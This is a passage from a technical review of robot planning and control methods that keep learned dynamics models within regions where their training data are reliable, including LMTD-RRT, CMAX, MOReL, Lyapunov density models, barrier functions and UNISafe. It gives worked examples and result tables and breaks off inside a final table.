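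This is conservative. The Lyapunov argument certified starting states up to 1.40 from the same data and a slope bound of 1.5, because it accounts for the controller's margin. But the planner can follow any route inside the trusted domain, whereas the Lyapunov certificate covers one controller and one target.

### Returning to the plan in one step

Small errors add up unless a controller corrects them. In the scalar example, one plan moves the state from 1 to 0.5 to 0, where it should stay. According to the model, this requires inputs of −0.7, −0.6 and then 0. If the controller applies them in open loop, the real state goes to 0.60 and then 0.14. It then keeps growing and leaves the trusted domain on the thirteenth step.

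With feedback, the controller measures the real state x̃ and picks the input that, according to the model, leads to the next planned state, u = xₖ₊₁ − 1.2x̃. At x̃ = 0.60, the input is −0.72, which brings the real state to 0.02. One step later, the state is practically zero.

Knuth and colleagues apply the same idea to models of the form

f̂(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u,

where g₀ and g₁ can be neural networks. At each step, the controller solves

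g₁(x̃ₖ)ũₖ = xₖ₊₁ − g₀(x̃ₖ)

for the input ũₖ. The model then predicts exactly xₖ₊₁, and the real system lands within ε of it. The next step starts from there and again ends within ε of the plan, so the deviation stays bounded however long the plan is.

The planner has to know in advance that this equation will have a solution, although it doesn't know where in the ε-ball the real state will be. Let L₀ and L₁ be the Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁, and let g₁⁺ be the pseudoinverse of g₁, which plays the role of an inverse when g₁ is not square. The correction to the planned input is at most

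‖ũ − u‖ ≤ ‖g₁⁺‖ (L₁ε‖u‖ + L₀ε) / (1 − ‖g₁⁺‖L₁ε).

The planner rejects a step if the denominator is not positive or if the correction could exceed the actuator's limits. In the scalar example, L₀ = 1.2, L₁ = 0 and g₁ = 1, so the correction is at most 1.2ε, or about 0.22. If the actuator can deliver at most 1, the plan can use at most 0.78.

The argument has a gap because the margin of ε allows for a deviation in the state but not for the feedback's change to the input. The corrected state-input pair can therefore lie more than ε from the planned pair and possibly outside D, where the error bound no longer applies. A wider margin that includes the input correction would close the gap. The scalar example is unaffected because the error there does not depend on the input.

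The search uses a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a standard method that grows a tree of reachable states from the start by trying random inputs and keeping those that lead towards new states. LMTD-RRT adds a step to the tree only if the step stays in the shrunken domain, the feedback law exists, and the ε-ball around the new state is free of obstacles. At the end, it also checks that the feedback can hold the final state. If the plan ends within a tolerance λ of the goal, the real system then stays within ε + λ of it.

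These guarantees hold if the estimates of L, L₀ and L₁ are all high enough. In the experiments, each estimate is meant to be high enough with probability 0.975, which gives about 0.93 for all three. This probability applies to the entire execution, regardless of the plan's length.

### Results on three simulated systems

Knuth and colleagues compare their planner with an ordinary RRT that uses a learned model but ignores the trusted domain and the feedback condition. They also train a second baseline model on the full data set, including the points they reserve for estimating L, and report the smaller of the baseline's two errors. The table gives the largest distance between the plan and the real trajectory in each run, averaged over runs, with the worst run in brackets.

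| System | Bound ε | LMTD-RRT with feedback | Baseline with feedback | LMTD-RRT without feedback | Baseline without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 0.215 | 0.099 (0.199) | 8.7 (15.2) | 12.8 (20.9) | 10.4 (15.3) |
| Quadrotor | 0.134 | 0.003 (0.008) | 10.6 (153) | 0.020 (0.040) | 4.3 (13.0) |
| Seven-joint arm | 0.111 | 0.010 (0.038) | 0.090 (1.27) | 0.036 (0.142) | 0.076 (0.28) |

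The two-dimensional system has sinusoidal dynamics, and its 9,000 training points fill an L-shaped region. Across 70 random pairs of start and goal, the worst deviation with feedback stays just below the bound. Without feedback, the same plans perform worse than the baseline's plans. The system drifts to the edge of the trusted domain, leaves it and diverges. Planning through reliable states is therefore not enough on this system, which also needs the feedback law to stay near the data.

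The quadrotor has six state variables and six inputs, so it is more fully actuated than an ordinary quadrotor with four rotors. The training set contains nine million points near hover, equivalent to a grid with fewer than four points per dimension across the twelve dimensions of state and input. The worst deviation over 100 runs is 0.008 in the paper's table and 0.011 in its text, both far below the bound of 0.134. Feedback increases the baseline's mean error because the feedback relies on a model that is badly wrong outside the training data. In a separate test with obstacles, the quadrotor never collided in 500 runs with different random seeds.

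For the simulated Kuka arm, the researchers recorded an expert's movements and added small random variations, which gave 2,475 training points. In an obstacle test with a different model and 15,266 points, none of 20 plans led to a collision, and the largest deviation was 0.107, within the bound of 0.111. The collision check for the arm samples random configurations in the ε-ball, so it can miss an obstacle even when the error bound is correct.

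LMTD-RRT also planned faster than the baseline on the first two systems because it can search close to the data. It took 4.5 seconds on the first, compared with 17 seconds for the baseline, and 100 seconds on the second, compared with 15 minutes. On the arm it was slower, taking 1.6 seconds compared with 0.17.

The comparison shows how badly a planner can fail when it ignores where its model's training data lie. Knuth and colleagues did not test other ways of judging reliability, such as ensembles or Gaussian processes, so the comparison doesn't establish that balls around the data work better.

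The method requires the true dynamics to be deterministic, because with noise two identical inputs can give different outputs, which makes the slope between them infinite. It also requires at least as many control inputs as state variables. A robot arm under velocity control meets this condition, but a pendulum does not, because it has two state variables and only one motor.

### Avoiding transitions that have failed

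*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents CMAX, a planner that treats the model as reliable everywhere except where it has already failed, whereas LMTD-RRT treats the model as reliable only near good data.

The method applies to deterministic systems with a finite set of actions and, in its simplest form, a finite set of N states. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The robot plans with an inaccurate model, carries out the first action and compares the result with the prediction. If they differ, the planner raises the cost of that action in that state to N but leaves the model's dynamics unchanged. A path that visits every state once costs at most N, so the planner tries other routes before it uses the faulty transition again.

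Planning around unreliable regions suits models that an engineer cannot easily correct, such as a physics simulator or a library of precomputed movements. It also needs little data, because one failed attempt is enough to mark a transition as wrong, while learning the true dynamics may take many.

Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the goal within N² steps, where N is the number of states, if two conditions hold. At every moment, some path to the goal must contain no transition already known to be wrong, and the initial estimates of the remaining cost must never be too high. If the robot can also search the whole state space before each action and the model has m wrong transitions, the limit is N(m + 1) steps. This is because an optimal path in the current model has at most N steps, and the robot either reaches the goal along it or discovers another wrong transition, which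 can happen at most m times. With 100 states and five wrong transitions, the limit is 600 steps.

In large state spaces, CMAX places a ball of chosen radius around each failure and penalizes the same action everywhere inside it. The robot then learns faster, but the condition for reaching the goal becomes stricter, because some path must stay outside all the balls. A smaller radius rules out fewer good transitions but requires more failures.

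In a simulated task, a gripper pushes a cube to a goal among obstacles that are missing from the model. CMAX succeeds in 80% of 20 trials. Methods that learn to correct the model succeed in 50% or 15%, depending on the type of learner, and a planner whose model includes the obstacles succeeds in 85%. On a real PR2, a two-armed research robot, the model represents a heavy dumbbell as light. The arm cannot lift the dumbbell over an obstacle, so after several failed attempts the robot carries it around the back. This takes 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light object. The robot also reaches its goal with a broken shoulder joint that the model represents as working.

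Avoidance becomes less effective as the model gets worse. Vemula and colleagues test this on a 100 × 100 grid where the robot slips on icy cells that the model treats as normal. They compare CMAX with RTAA*, a search method that in this test corrects the model as it runs, and with Q-learning, which learns the cost of each action from experience without using the model's predictions.

| Share of icy cells | CMAX, mean steps | RTAA* with model updates | Q-learning |
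|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 78 | 3,914 |
| 40% | 231 | 219 | 1,220 |
| 80% | 2,869 | 2,185 | 996 |

When most of the grid behaves differently from the model, a robot that ignores the model reaches the goal in about a third of the steps. Vemula and colleagues acknowledge a more extreme case, in which the model omits a door's spring. The model is then wrong about every transition that opens the door, and CMAX would not open it in a reasonable time.

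CMAX gives no safety guarantee, because it discovers model errors only by taking an action and observing an outcome that the model did not predict. That is acceptable when a wrong prediction only makes a robot arm stop short, but the first wrong prediction could destroy a drone.

### When every route uses a wrong transition

A robot that has to lift a heavy object onto a higher table cannot avoid the lift, even if its model predicts the result wrongly. CMAX penalizes each failed lift, and as the robot repeats the task, the penalties accumulate until it gets stuck. *CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2020) lets the planner use a wrongly modeled transition once the robot has learned its value.

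After a failure, the robot records the value

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + V(s′),

where c is the cost of the step, s′ is the state that the robot actually reached, and V(s′) is the estimated cost from there to the goal. Suppose a robot slips two cells instead of one, and the cell where it lands is four steps from the goal. If each step costs 1, the planner assigns a cost of 5 to that action and compares it with the other routes. It doesn't need to predict the slip, because it already has an estimate of everything that follows.

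To guarantee that the robot reaches the goal, CMAX++ instead requires an optimistic model, one that never overestimates the true cost of reaching the goal from any state. A model that treats a heavy object as light satisfies this condition, since the extra weight can only make the task harder. Under this condition, the robot reaches the goal within N³ steps in every repetition, and after enough repetitions it follows a lowest-cost path.

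Under the weaker condition, the worst case rises from N² to N³ steps, and the robot may need many attempts to learn accurate values. An adaptive version therefore follows CMAX as long as CMAX's estimated cost is within a set factor of the CMAX++ estimate, and reduces this factor with each repetition.

In one simulation, a mobile robot has to drive 200 laps on a track with icy patches. With CMAX, it gets stuck in the ice and finishes all the laps on 2 of 10 tracks. With CMAX++ or its adaptive version, it finishes on all 10. In a simulated pick-and-place task with a heavy object, CMAX completes 20 repetitions in one of five set-ups, and CMAX++ does so in all five. The average number of steps with CMAX++ falls from 17 in the first repetition to 10.8 in the last.

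The robot that must lift the object therefore needs to stop avoiding the region and learn about it. CMAX++ learns the cost of each action there, which is enough to choose a route without learning a full model of the dynamics.

### Predicting where a model is good enough

Before planning a new task, a robot can also use earlier runs to learn where its model tends to fail. *Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model for Planning* (McConachie, Power and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to a robot that moves a rope. The planner represents the rope as an elastic band, which is fast to simulate but has no minimum length, so the model cannot predict that slack rope will catch on a hook.

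The researchers run many plans, compare the model's predictions with the outcomes, and label each transition as reliable or unreliable. They then train a classifier to predict this label. If the classifier labels a transition unreliable, the planner accepts it with probability e^(−kp) and otherwise rejects it, where p is the classifier's accuracy on test data and k is a constant that the engineer chooses. With k = 5 and p = 0.9, the planner accepts about 1% of these transitions.

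This exception keeps the planner from failing when the classifier wrongly rejects a transition that every route needs. It also preserves probabilistic completeness, which means that if a plan exists in the simplified model, the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the search continues. This does not guarantee that the plan will work on the real rope. McConachie and colleagues report that the classifier significantly raises the success rate in several simulated scenes with hooks. They also note a limit that more data cannot remove, because the simplified state leaves out information. For example, if the model describes a car only by its position, the same transition may be reliable at low speed but unreliable at high speed, when the car may hit a wall before it can turn.

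LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022), in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, predict the size of the model's error instead of a yes-or-no label. Their model deviation estimator is a small neural network that estimates the distance between the predicted and real next states. The model precondition is the set of state-action pairs where this estimate is below a tolerance. The same estimator can serve tasks that need different precision, because only the tolerance changes.

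An estimate that is too low leads the robot into a failure, while one that is too high only makes the planner cautious. The training loss reflects this by penalizing underestimates more heavily:

c₁ max(0, d − d̂)² + c₂ max(0, d̂ − d)², with c₁ > c₂.

If the real error is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, an ordinary squared loss gives an estimate of 0.5. When c₁ is four times c₂, the estimate rises to 0.8.

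LaGrassa and Kroemer give the planner several models and let it use the fastest one whose precondition holds. If none qualifies, the planner drops the transition. They test this on a real Franka arm placing a steel rod in a box or a drawer. In a simple geometric model, the gripper holds the rod rigidly. In reality, if the arm grips the rod near its end, the rod pivots and usually falls or hits the container.

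| Planner | Mean planning time, box | Mean planning time, drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preconditions, several models | 0.40 s | 3.69 s |
| Simulator only | 31.23 s | 103.34 s |
| Geometric model only | 0.19 s | No plan found |

The geometric model is fastest for the box, but its plans often fail on the real robot because the top-ranked ones grip the rod at the end. With learned preconditions, the planner tends to choose grips near the centre, and its plans succeed much more often. Ten starting states per task are enough to show a large difference in speed but give only a rough idea of the success rates.

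The estimators are far from exact. When the arm drops a rod, the geometric model is wrong by 8.3 cm on average, and the estimator predicts that error to within 1.9 cm. For a model that represents only the drawer, the average error is 11.6 cm, and the estimator's prediction of it is off by 7.6 cm. But the estimator always predicts a large error for this model, which is enough for the planner to avoid using it.

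In *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer, 2024), the robot chooses its own training runs because collecting failures on a real robot is expensive. A Gaussian process replaces the neural network, and a pair belongs to the precondition only if the estimated error plus a multiple of its standard deviation is below the tolerance. The robot generates several trajectories that should reach a goal and executes the one it expects to provide the most useful information. It accepts risky trajectories early in training and becomes more cautious as it collects more data.

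In the real experiment, a robot arm waters a potted plant using a model that predicts where the water goes but ignores the leaves. The robot learns that it can pour from below the leaves but not from above them. LaGrassa and colleagues report an improvement of about 80% after four real trajectories, though they tested only five problems at each stage.

Their comparison also supports the claim that a task needs only part of the state space. In one scenario, a robot that explored with random actions learned to classify transitions accurately but never found a plan to the goal, because its data did not cover the states the task requires.

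### MOReL and the halt state

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot collect more. A policy that maximizes reward in a model learned from this data tends to favor states where the model overestimates the reward. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides states into known and unknown ones to keep the learner out of the unknown ones. Older algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX also divided states this way, but for a different purpose.

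Here the next state may be random, so the model predicts a probability distribution. MOReL works in four steps:

1. It fits a model to the recorded data.
2. It marks a state-action pair as known if it can guarantee that the predicted and true distributions are within α of each other. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any event. All other pairs count as unknown.
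3. It adds an artificial state called HALT. Every unknown pair leads there, no action leads out, and each step in HALT brings a penalty.
4. It looks for the policy with the highest return in this altered model, which the paper calls the pessimistic model.

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the reward in HALT is −1 per step. A cautious policy that earns 0.5 at every step has a return of 5. A bolder policy earns 1 per step in the unaltered model, for a return of 10, but its fourth step uses an unknown state-action pair. In the pessimistic model, the bolder policy earns about 3.4 over four steps and then loses 6.6 in HALT, for a total of −3.1. The learner therefore chooses the cautious policy.

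This procedure bounds the true return from below because HALT is the worst thing that can happen. Imagine running the same policy in the pessimistic model and in reality. Until the first unknown pair, the two differ only by the small error that α allows. After that, the pessimistic model assigns the lowest possible reward forever, and reality cannot be worse. If R is the largest possible reward and D₀ is the distance between the learned and true distributions of starting states, then

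J(π) ≥ Jₚ(π) − 2R D₀/(1 − γ) − 2γRα/(1 − γ)²,

where J(π) is the true expected return of policy π and Jₚ(π) its return in the pessimistic model. The bound holds for every policy, including the one that the learner picks because it looks best.

The last term grows quickly as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and α = 0.01, it is 1.8, while returns can range from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 198, and no return can fall below −100, so the bound is uninformative unless the model is much more accurate.

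Pessimism may also lead MOReL to reject the best policy if that policy soon enters an unknown region. Kidambi and colleagues bound the resulting loss by 2R/(1 − γ) times the expected value of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the best policy first uses an unknown pair. With γ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.1R if T is 50 and 11.8R if T is 5. More data help only if they cover the pairs that the best policy uses. MOReL achieves the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of benchmark task and data set, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier algorithm.

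The theorem assumes a detector that never marks an unreliable pair as known, which nobody can build without knowing something about the true dynamics. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the practical version, which trains several models and marks a pair as unknown when their predictions differ by more than a threshold. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual measure of this difference, the largest expected distance between the next states that any two of the models predict. But models trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, in which case the lower bound can fail.

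Other work varies the penalty and the way unknown pairs are detected. MOPO, which appeared at about the same time as MOReL, subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of stopping at unknown pairs. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares MOPO with MOReL and proves a performance guarantee for a version of MOReL that also learns the reward function and uses a set of known pairs that is easier to construct. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs when they enter unfamiliar regions, and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a HALT state whose reward is zero. A reward of zero discourages a policy from entering these regions only if it could earn more by continuing, so in a task where every step has a negative reward, the policy would have an incentive to stop early.

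### What each proof covers

All these planners avoid unreliable regions, but their proofs concern different quantities.

| Method | Treatment of unreliable regions | What the proof covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMTD-RRT | The plan keeps a margin from them | The real system stays within ε of the plan and ends near the goal | Valid Lipschitz estimates, deterministic dynamics, as many inputs as states |
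| CMAX | A transition becomes expensive after it fails | The robot eventually reaches the goal | Some route always avoids the known failures |
| CMAX++ | A failed transition gets a learned cost | The robot reaches the goal, in the long run at the lowest cost | The model never overestimates the true cost |
| Reliability classifiers and model preconditions | The planner rejects all or most of the transitions it judges unreliable | Nothing about execution | None |
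| MOReL | Simulated runs end in a penalized state | A lower bound on the expected return | No unreliable pair counts as known |

MOReL's HALT state exists only in the model, so nothing stops the trained policy when it meets an unknown state-action pair on the real system. The guarantee bounds the average return, so some runs can still end badly. CMAX likewise lets the robot pass through any state on its way to the goal.

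Only LMTD-RRT restricts where the real system goes, and it does so using an input that can undo any deviation in a single step. On a pendulum with one motor, the controller cannot correct the angle and the speed independently in one step. It may need several steps, during which the pendulum can leave the trusted domain. Some control theorists therefore look for controllers that keep a system in regions where its training data are dense, even when the system has fewer inputs than states.

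## Whether a controller can stay where its model is reliable

Suppose an engineer fits the model x⁺ = 1.2x + u to runs with small inputs, so the data cover |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.1, and suppose for now that the model is exact in this range. The system starts at x = 0.8, and the controller may use only inputs that the data cover. The strongest push towards zero is u = −0.1. Applying it at every step takes the state to 0.86, then 0.93, then 1.02. The state leaves the range of the data at the third step, although the data covered every earlier state and every input.

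Without control, the state x grows by 0.2x at each step. The input can subtract at most 0.1, which balances the growth at x = 0.5. The controller can therefore hold the system anywhere within |x| ≤ 0.5, but if the system starts outside that range, its distance from the range grows by at least a fifth per step. A stronger input might bring the state back, but the engineer has no data on its effect.

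A rule that compares only the present state and input with the data accepts all three steps. A planner that looks ahead can detect that the state will leave the data, but only if this happens within its horizon. From x = 0.51, the state takes 22 steps to leave the data, so a ten-step horizon is too short. LMTD-RRT relies on feedback that undoes any deviation in one step, and without such feedback its plans diverged on one test system. Here, even holding the state at 0.8 would require an input of −0.16, which the data do not cover.

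Region avoidance therefore needs a control-invariant set inside the data, and showing that a set is invariant takes a proof, not just a check of the data. The size of the set depends on which inputs the engineer recorded. If the recorded inputs had reached 0.2, the controller could have kept the state within |x| ≤ 1 from any starting point in that range.

### Lyapunov density models

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, define a function that describes such sets for every level of data density at once. Let P(x, u) be the probability density of the training data, so that −log P is low where data are dense and high where they are sparse. For a deterministic system x⁺ = f(x, u), a Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G that meets two conditions at every state and input:

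G(x, u) ≥ −log P(x, u), and

G(f(x, u), u′) ≤ G(x, u) for some next input u′.

Suppose G(x, u) ≤ −log c for some density c. The first condition implies that the data density at (x, u) is at least c. The second implies that the controller can choose a next input that keeps G at or below −log c, and it can do this at every later step, so the density never falls below c. This is the level-set argument of Lyapunov's method, with the data density in place of the distance from a target.

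Many functions meet both conditions, and some of them certify very small sets. The one that gives the largest control-invariant sets is

G(x₀, u₀) = min over u₁, u₂, … of max over k ≥ 0 of −log P(xₖ, uₖ).

The maximum is the value at the point where a trajectory meets the sparsest data, and the minimum is the lowest such value that the controller can achieve through its choice of later inputs. In the scalar example, the pair (0.8, −0.1) lies in dense data, but its G is high because every trajectory that starts with it passes through states that the data do not cover.

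The formula covers infinitely many steps, but dynamic programming can compute it. The algorithm starts with G = −log P and repeats the update

G(x, u) ← max{−log P(x, u), min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′)}.

Each repetition extends the lookahead by one step. In the scalar example, the limit of the range of states that still look safe falls from 1 to 0.92, 0.85 and 0.79, and approaches 0.5 with further repetitions. The third update rules out starting at 0.8, from which the trajectory left the region covered by the data at the third step.

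Kang and colleagues show how much the data matter with a two-dimensional linear system that spirals outwards without control. When the data come from random inputs centred on zero, the densest region is large, but the controller can keep the system inside only a very small part of it. When the data come from a noisy stabilizing controller, it can keep the system inside most of the dense region. In another case, the data form a ring around the origin. The system can circle indefinitely inside a ring-shaped set, but if it starts from some of the states in the data outside this set, it inevitably leaves the data.

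### Learning the function from recorded transitions

The update uses the true dynamics f, which the engineer doesn't have. Kang and colleagues replace f(x, u) with the next state in each recorded transition, so they can learn G without a dynamics model or further experiments. They first train a neural network to estimate the data density. A second network represents G, and a third learns to choose the inputs that minimize G. The training resembles standard reinforcement learning, except that it tracks the worst density on a trajectory instead of adding up rewards.

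The learned G can itself be wrong for unfamiliar inputs. If it is too low there, the third network will choose those inputs. The researchers therefore add a term to the training loss that discourages low values of G for inputs outside the data.

A model predictive controller searches for the highest-reward plan that satisfies G(x, u) ≤ −log c at every step. A plain density constraint would require only −log P(x, u) ≤ −log c.

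For every planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct an example in which the plain density constraint fails even though the planner knows the dynamics and the data density exactly. In the ten-step version, an agent starts at 0, moves along the integers and earns a reward for moving right. The data cover moves left as far as −10, where they also cover staying still, and moves right as far as 10. Under the plain density constraint, the agent starts to the right because its ten-step plan meets the constraint. The data contain no moves back, so it ends up at 10, where the data consist of many different inputs, each very rare. With the constraint on G, the agent goes left and stays at −10, and every state-input pair on its way has a probability of at least 1/22.

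### What remains under approximation error

A learned G is only approximate, and Kang and colleagues bound the effect of the errors. Let δ be the largest error in the estimated log density, and ε the average error of fitting G at each update. Let R be the largest factor by which any sequence of inputs can raise the data density from its starting value. During training, they discount future values of G by a factor γ below 1. If the learned G is at most −log c at the start, then after many updates there are inputs that keep

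log P(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ γ⁻ᵏ [log c − Rεeᵟ/(c(1 − γ))] − δ.

The factor γ⁻ᵏ grows exponentially with the number of steps k. Even with no learning error, the guaranteed density after 20 steps is only about 6 × 10⁻⁹ for γ = 0.9 and c = 0.1. Without discounting, the bound does not weaken with time, but the proof also requires the difference between G and the density model to become negligible after a fixed number of steps. Both versions divide the fitting error by c, so the guarantee is weakest where data are sparse.

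Both results also show only that suitable inputs exist, not that the planner will find them. The model can be inaccurate even in a familiar state. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this but use density because it is simple and common in earlier work.

They test the method on three simulated tasks: a one-legged hopping robot that must reach different positions, a lunar lander, and glucose control for a patient with diabetes. On each task, they compare four planners that use the same learned dynamics. Three have a constraint, either on G, on the data density, or on the disagreement among an ensemble of models, and the fourth has none. With the best threshold for each method, the constraint on G gives the highest median reward over five random seeds on all three tasks. It also gives the highest total when they add up the rewards over a range of thresholds. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeds.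 They present the comparison in bar charts and use the rate of failures, such as falls, as a proxy for leaving the data.

The hopper also shows that a controller can satisfy the constraint without completing its task. The robot falls over with a loose threshold and hops to its goal with a medium one. With the strictest threshold, it stays in familiar states by standing still.

### Barrier functions from safe demonstrations

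A control barrier function B also describes a set that the system can stay in. It is positive or zero inside the set and negative outside, and at every state some input must satisfy

Ḃ(x, u) ≥ −α(B(x)),

where Ḃ is the rate of change of B, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Deep inside the set, B may fall quickly. At the edge, where B is zero, it may not fall at all. A safety filter based on B changes a proposed input only as far as this inequality requires.

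Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn such a function from camera images. One network compresses each image into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and another learns how the latent state changes with the input. A third represents B, and its training loss encourages three properties:

- B is positive at states from the demonstrations.
- B is negative at artificial states just outside them.
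- B satisfies the inequality for the recorded states and inputs.

The demonstrations contain no failures, so the researchers have to generate the artificial states. They train a model of which inputs the demonstrator tends to choose, sample inputs to which it assigns low probability, and use the learned dynamics to predict the next state. These predicted states lie close to the demonstrations, which helps the network place the boundary.

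The demonstrations must also exclude states from which failure is already unavoidable, so the person collecting the data has to supply some of the invariance that the function should capture.

Castañeda and colleagues test the filter in two simulations. In the first, a round robot crosses a room with a square obstacle, and the reference controller steers it straight toward a goal. In the second, a car drives through a corridor with four right-angle turns, and the reference controller always steers it straight ahead. The collision rate is the share of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room. Intervention is the sum of the squared changes the filter makes to the input. For each of the other two filters, the table uses the threshold that gave the fewest collisions.

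| Filter | Room: collision rate | Room: intervention | Corridor: collision rate | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Density of the demonstrator's inputs | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier function leads to fewer collisions than the density filter and changes the inputs less, even though the density filter has the advantage of using the true state instead of images. But when none of 200 sampled inputs meets the threshold, the density and ensemble filters apply the reference input unchanged, which may account for some of their collisions.

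The corridor also tests long-term avoidance better than the room does, because the car must begin to turn before it reaches the wall. The robot in the room can stop at once, so it can hold any position.

Castañeda and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee control invariance. Training encourages the three conditions only at a finite set of points, and the inequality may fail between them. The grid check that Berkenkamp and colleagues use for such gaps is impractical for states learned from images.

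### High uncertainty as a failure

A world model combines a latent state with its learned dynamics, which lets a robot predict the results of its actions from camera images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimization with such a model can favor actions whose outcomes it predicts too optimistically, as also happens in offline reinforcement learning.

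*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data show the car entering only one of them. When the model predicts what happens as the car enters the other, its predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place. The predicted state resembles those in the training data, so a check on that state alone misses the error. The filter has to check the whole transition, from the present state and input to the next state.

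Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a normal distribution with a mean and a spread. It measures how much these distributions disagree by subtracting their average entropy from the entropy of their mixture. This separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness. For example, if two networks predict a single number with means four units apart and standard deviations of 1, the measure is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69. With standard deviations of 4, the predictions largely overlap and the measure falls to 0.12.

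A transition counts as out-of-distribution if this measure exceeds a threshold ε. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, using runs held back from training. For each run, they find the uncertainty value that all but a small share of its steps stay below. They then choose ε to cover a target share of the runs. With 99 runs and a target of 95%, ε is the 95th smallest of the per-run values.

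This procedure limits false alarms on new runs from the training distribution, but it does not limit how often the filter misses unfamiliar transitions, because the calibration data contain none.

The filter combines uncertainty with the failures that the model already recognizes. A classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative in a known failure. With D as the uncertainty of the transition that led to z, and κ as a positive scaling factor, the combined margin is

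m = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − D)}.

It is negative if the robot has failed or if the model's prediction is unreliable. The filter then needs the worst margin that the robot will meet if it acts as well as possible from now on. Apart from a discount factor, this safety value V satisfies

V = min{m, max over u of V⁺},

where V⁺ is the safety value after the next step. This is the update for Lyapunov density models with the signs reversed and the margin in place of the data density. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid either a failure or an unreliable prediction. The filter lets a proposed action through if it leads to a value above a small margin, and otherwise applies the action with the highest predicted value.

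### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

Seo and colleagues first test the filter on a simulated car whose true safe set they can compute. The training data consist of 1,000 safe runs. The learned value function classifies states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.94. The balanced accuracy is 0.77 with a density estimate that uses only the latent state and 0.92 with one that also uses the input, so most of the improvement comes from judging transitions instead of states.

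In a harder simulation, a robot arm must pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The training data contain 3,000 runs, and the researchers test each filter from 1,000 starting conditions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither within the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
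| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with total variance as the uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe cuts the failure rate by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but it completes only slightly more tasks because many runs that would have failed now time out instead. The version based on total variance, which does not separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness, fails even less often but leaves more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

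In the hardware test, a Franka arm with two cameras removes a block from a Jenga tower and places it on top. The world model learns from 720 recorded runs, 90 of which end in failure. Seo and colleagues then replay 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapses less often with UNISafe than with a filter based only on the recorded failures.

The method does not guarantee safety, as the paper acknowledges. The conformal calibration covers only the uncertainty threshold, and reinforcement learning approximates the value function without a proof. The method also requires the robot to start in a familiar, safe state and assumes no unknown disturbances.

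### Disturbances in a learned state

That last assumption fails in many everyday tasks. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the same movement may succeed or flip the egg, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. UNISafe optimizes for the average predicted outcome, so it can overrate an action that usually works.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, plan for the worst plausible outcome instead. An engineer can state a range for friction or wind in a physical model, but a latent state has no such quantities, so their method, LUCID, perturbs the model's prediction of the next latent state. It searches for the perturbation that leads to the lowest safety value, within two limits. The perturbed prediction must stay close to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two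 distributions differ, and must rarely produce latent states unlike the training data. Conformal prediction sets both thresholds.

The safety value now satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over u of min over f′ of E[V(z⁺)]},

where f′ ranges over the permitted predictions and E is the average over the next states that f′ predicts. The controller picks the input first, and the disturbance then responds in the most harmful way.

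UNISafe uses out-of-distribution detection to keep the robot away from unfamiliar transitions, while LUCID uses it to keep implausible states out of the imagined disturbances. Without this limit, LUCID's search finds latent states that don't correspond to anything physical, and nearly every action appears to end in failure.

Seo and Bajcsy prove that the robust value never exceeds the true safety value if the true dynamics lie within the permitted set and the solution is exact. The neural networks only approximate that solution. The calibration makes it likely that the set contains the dynamics of a new run, but only on average over runs like those in the calibration data. Seo and Bajcsy warn that this coverage may weaken once the search for disturbances moves away from those data.

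In a simulated pouring task, a robot arm tilts one block so that a second block slides onto a third. The robot cannot observe the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness, which vary. The table gives results for two policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one trained to imitate successful runs.

| Filter | Reinforcement learning: success / failure | Imitation: success / failure |
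|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 54% | 55% / 42% |
| Average outcome | 45% / 54% | 56% / 40% |
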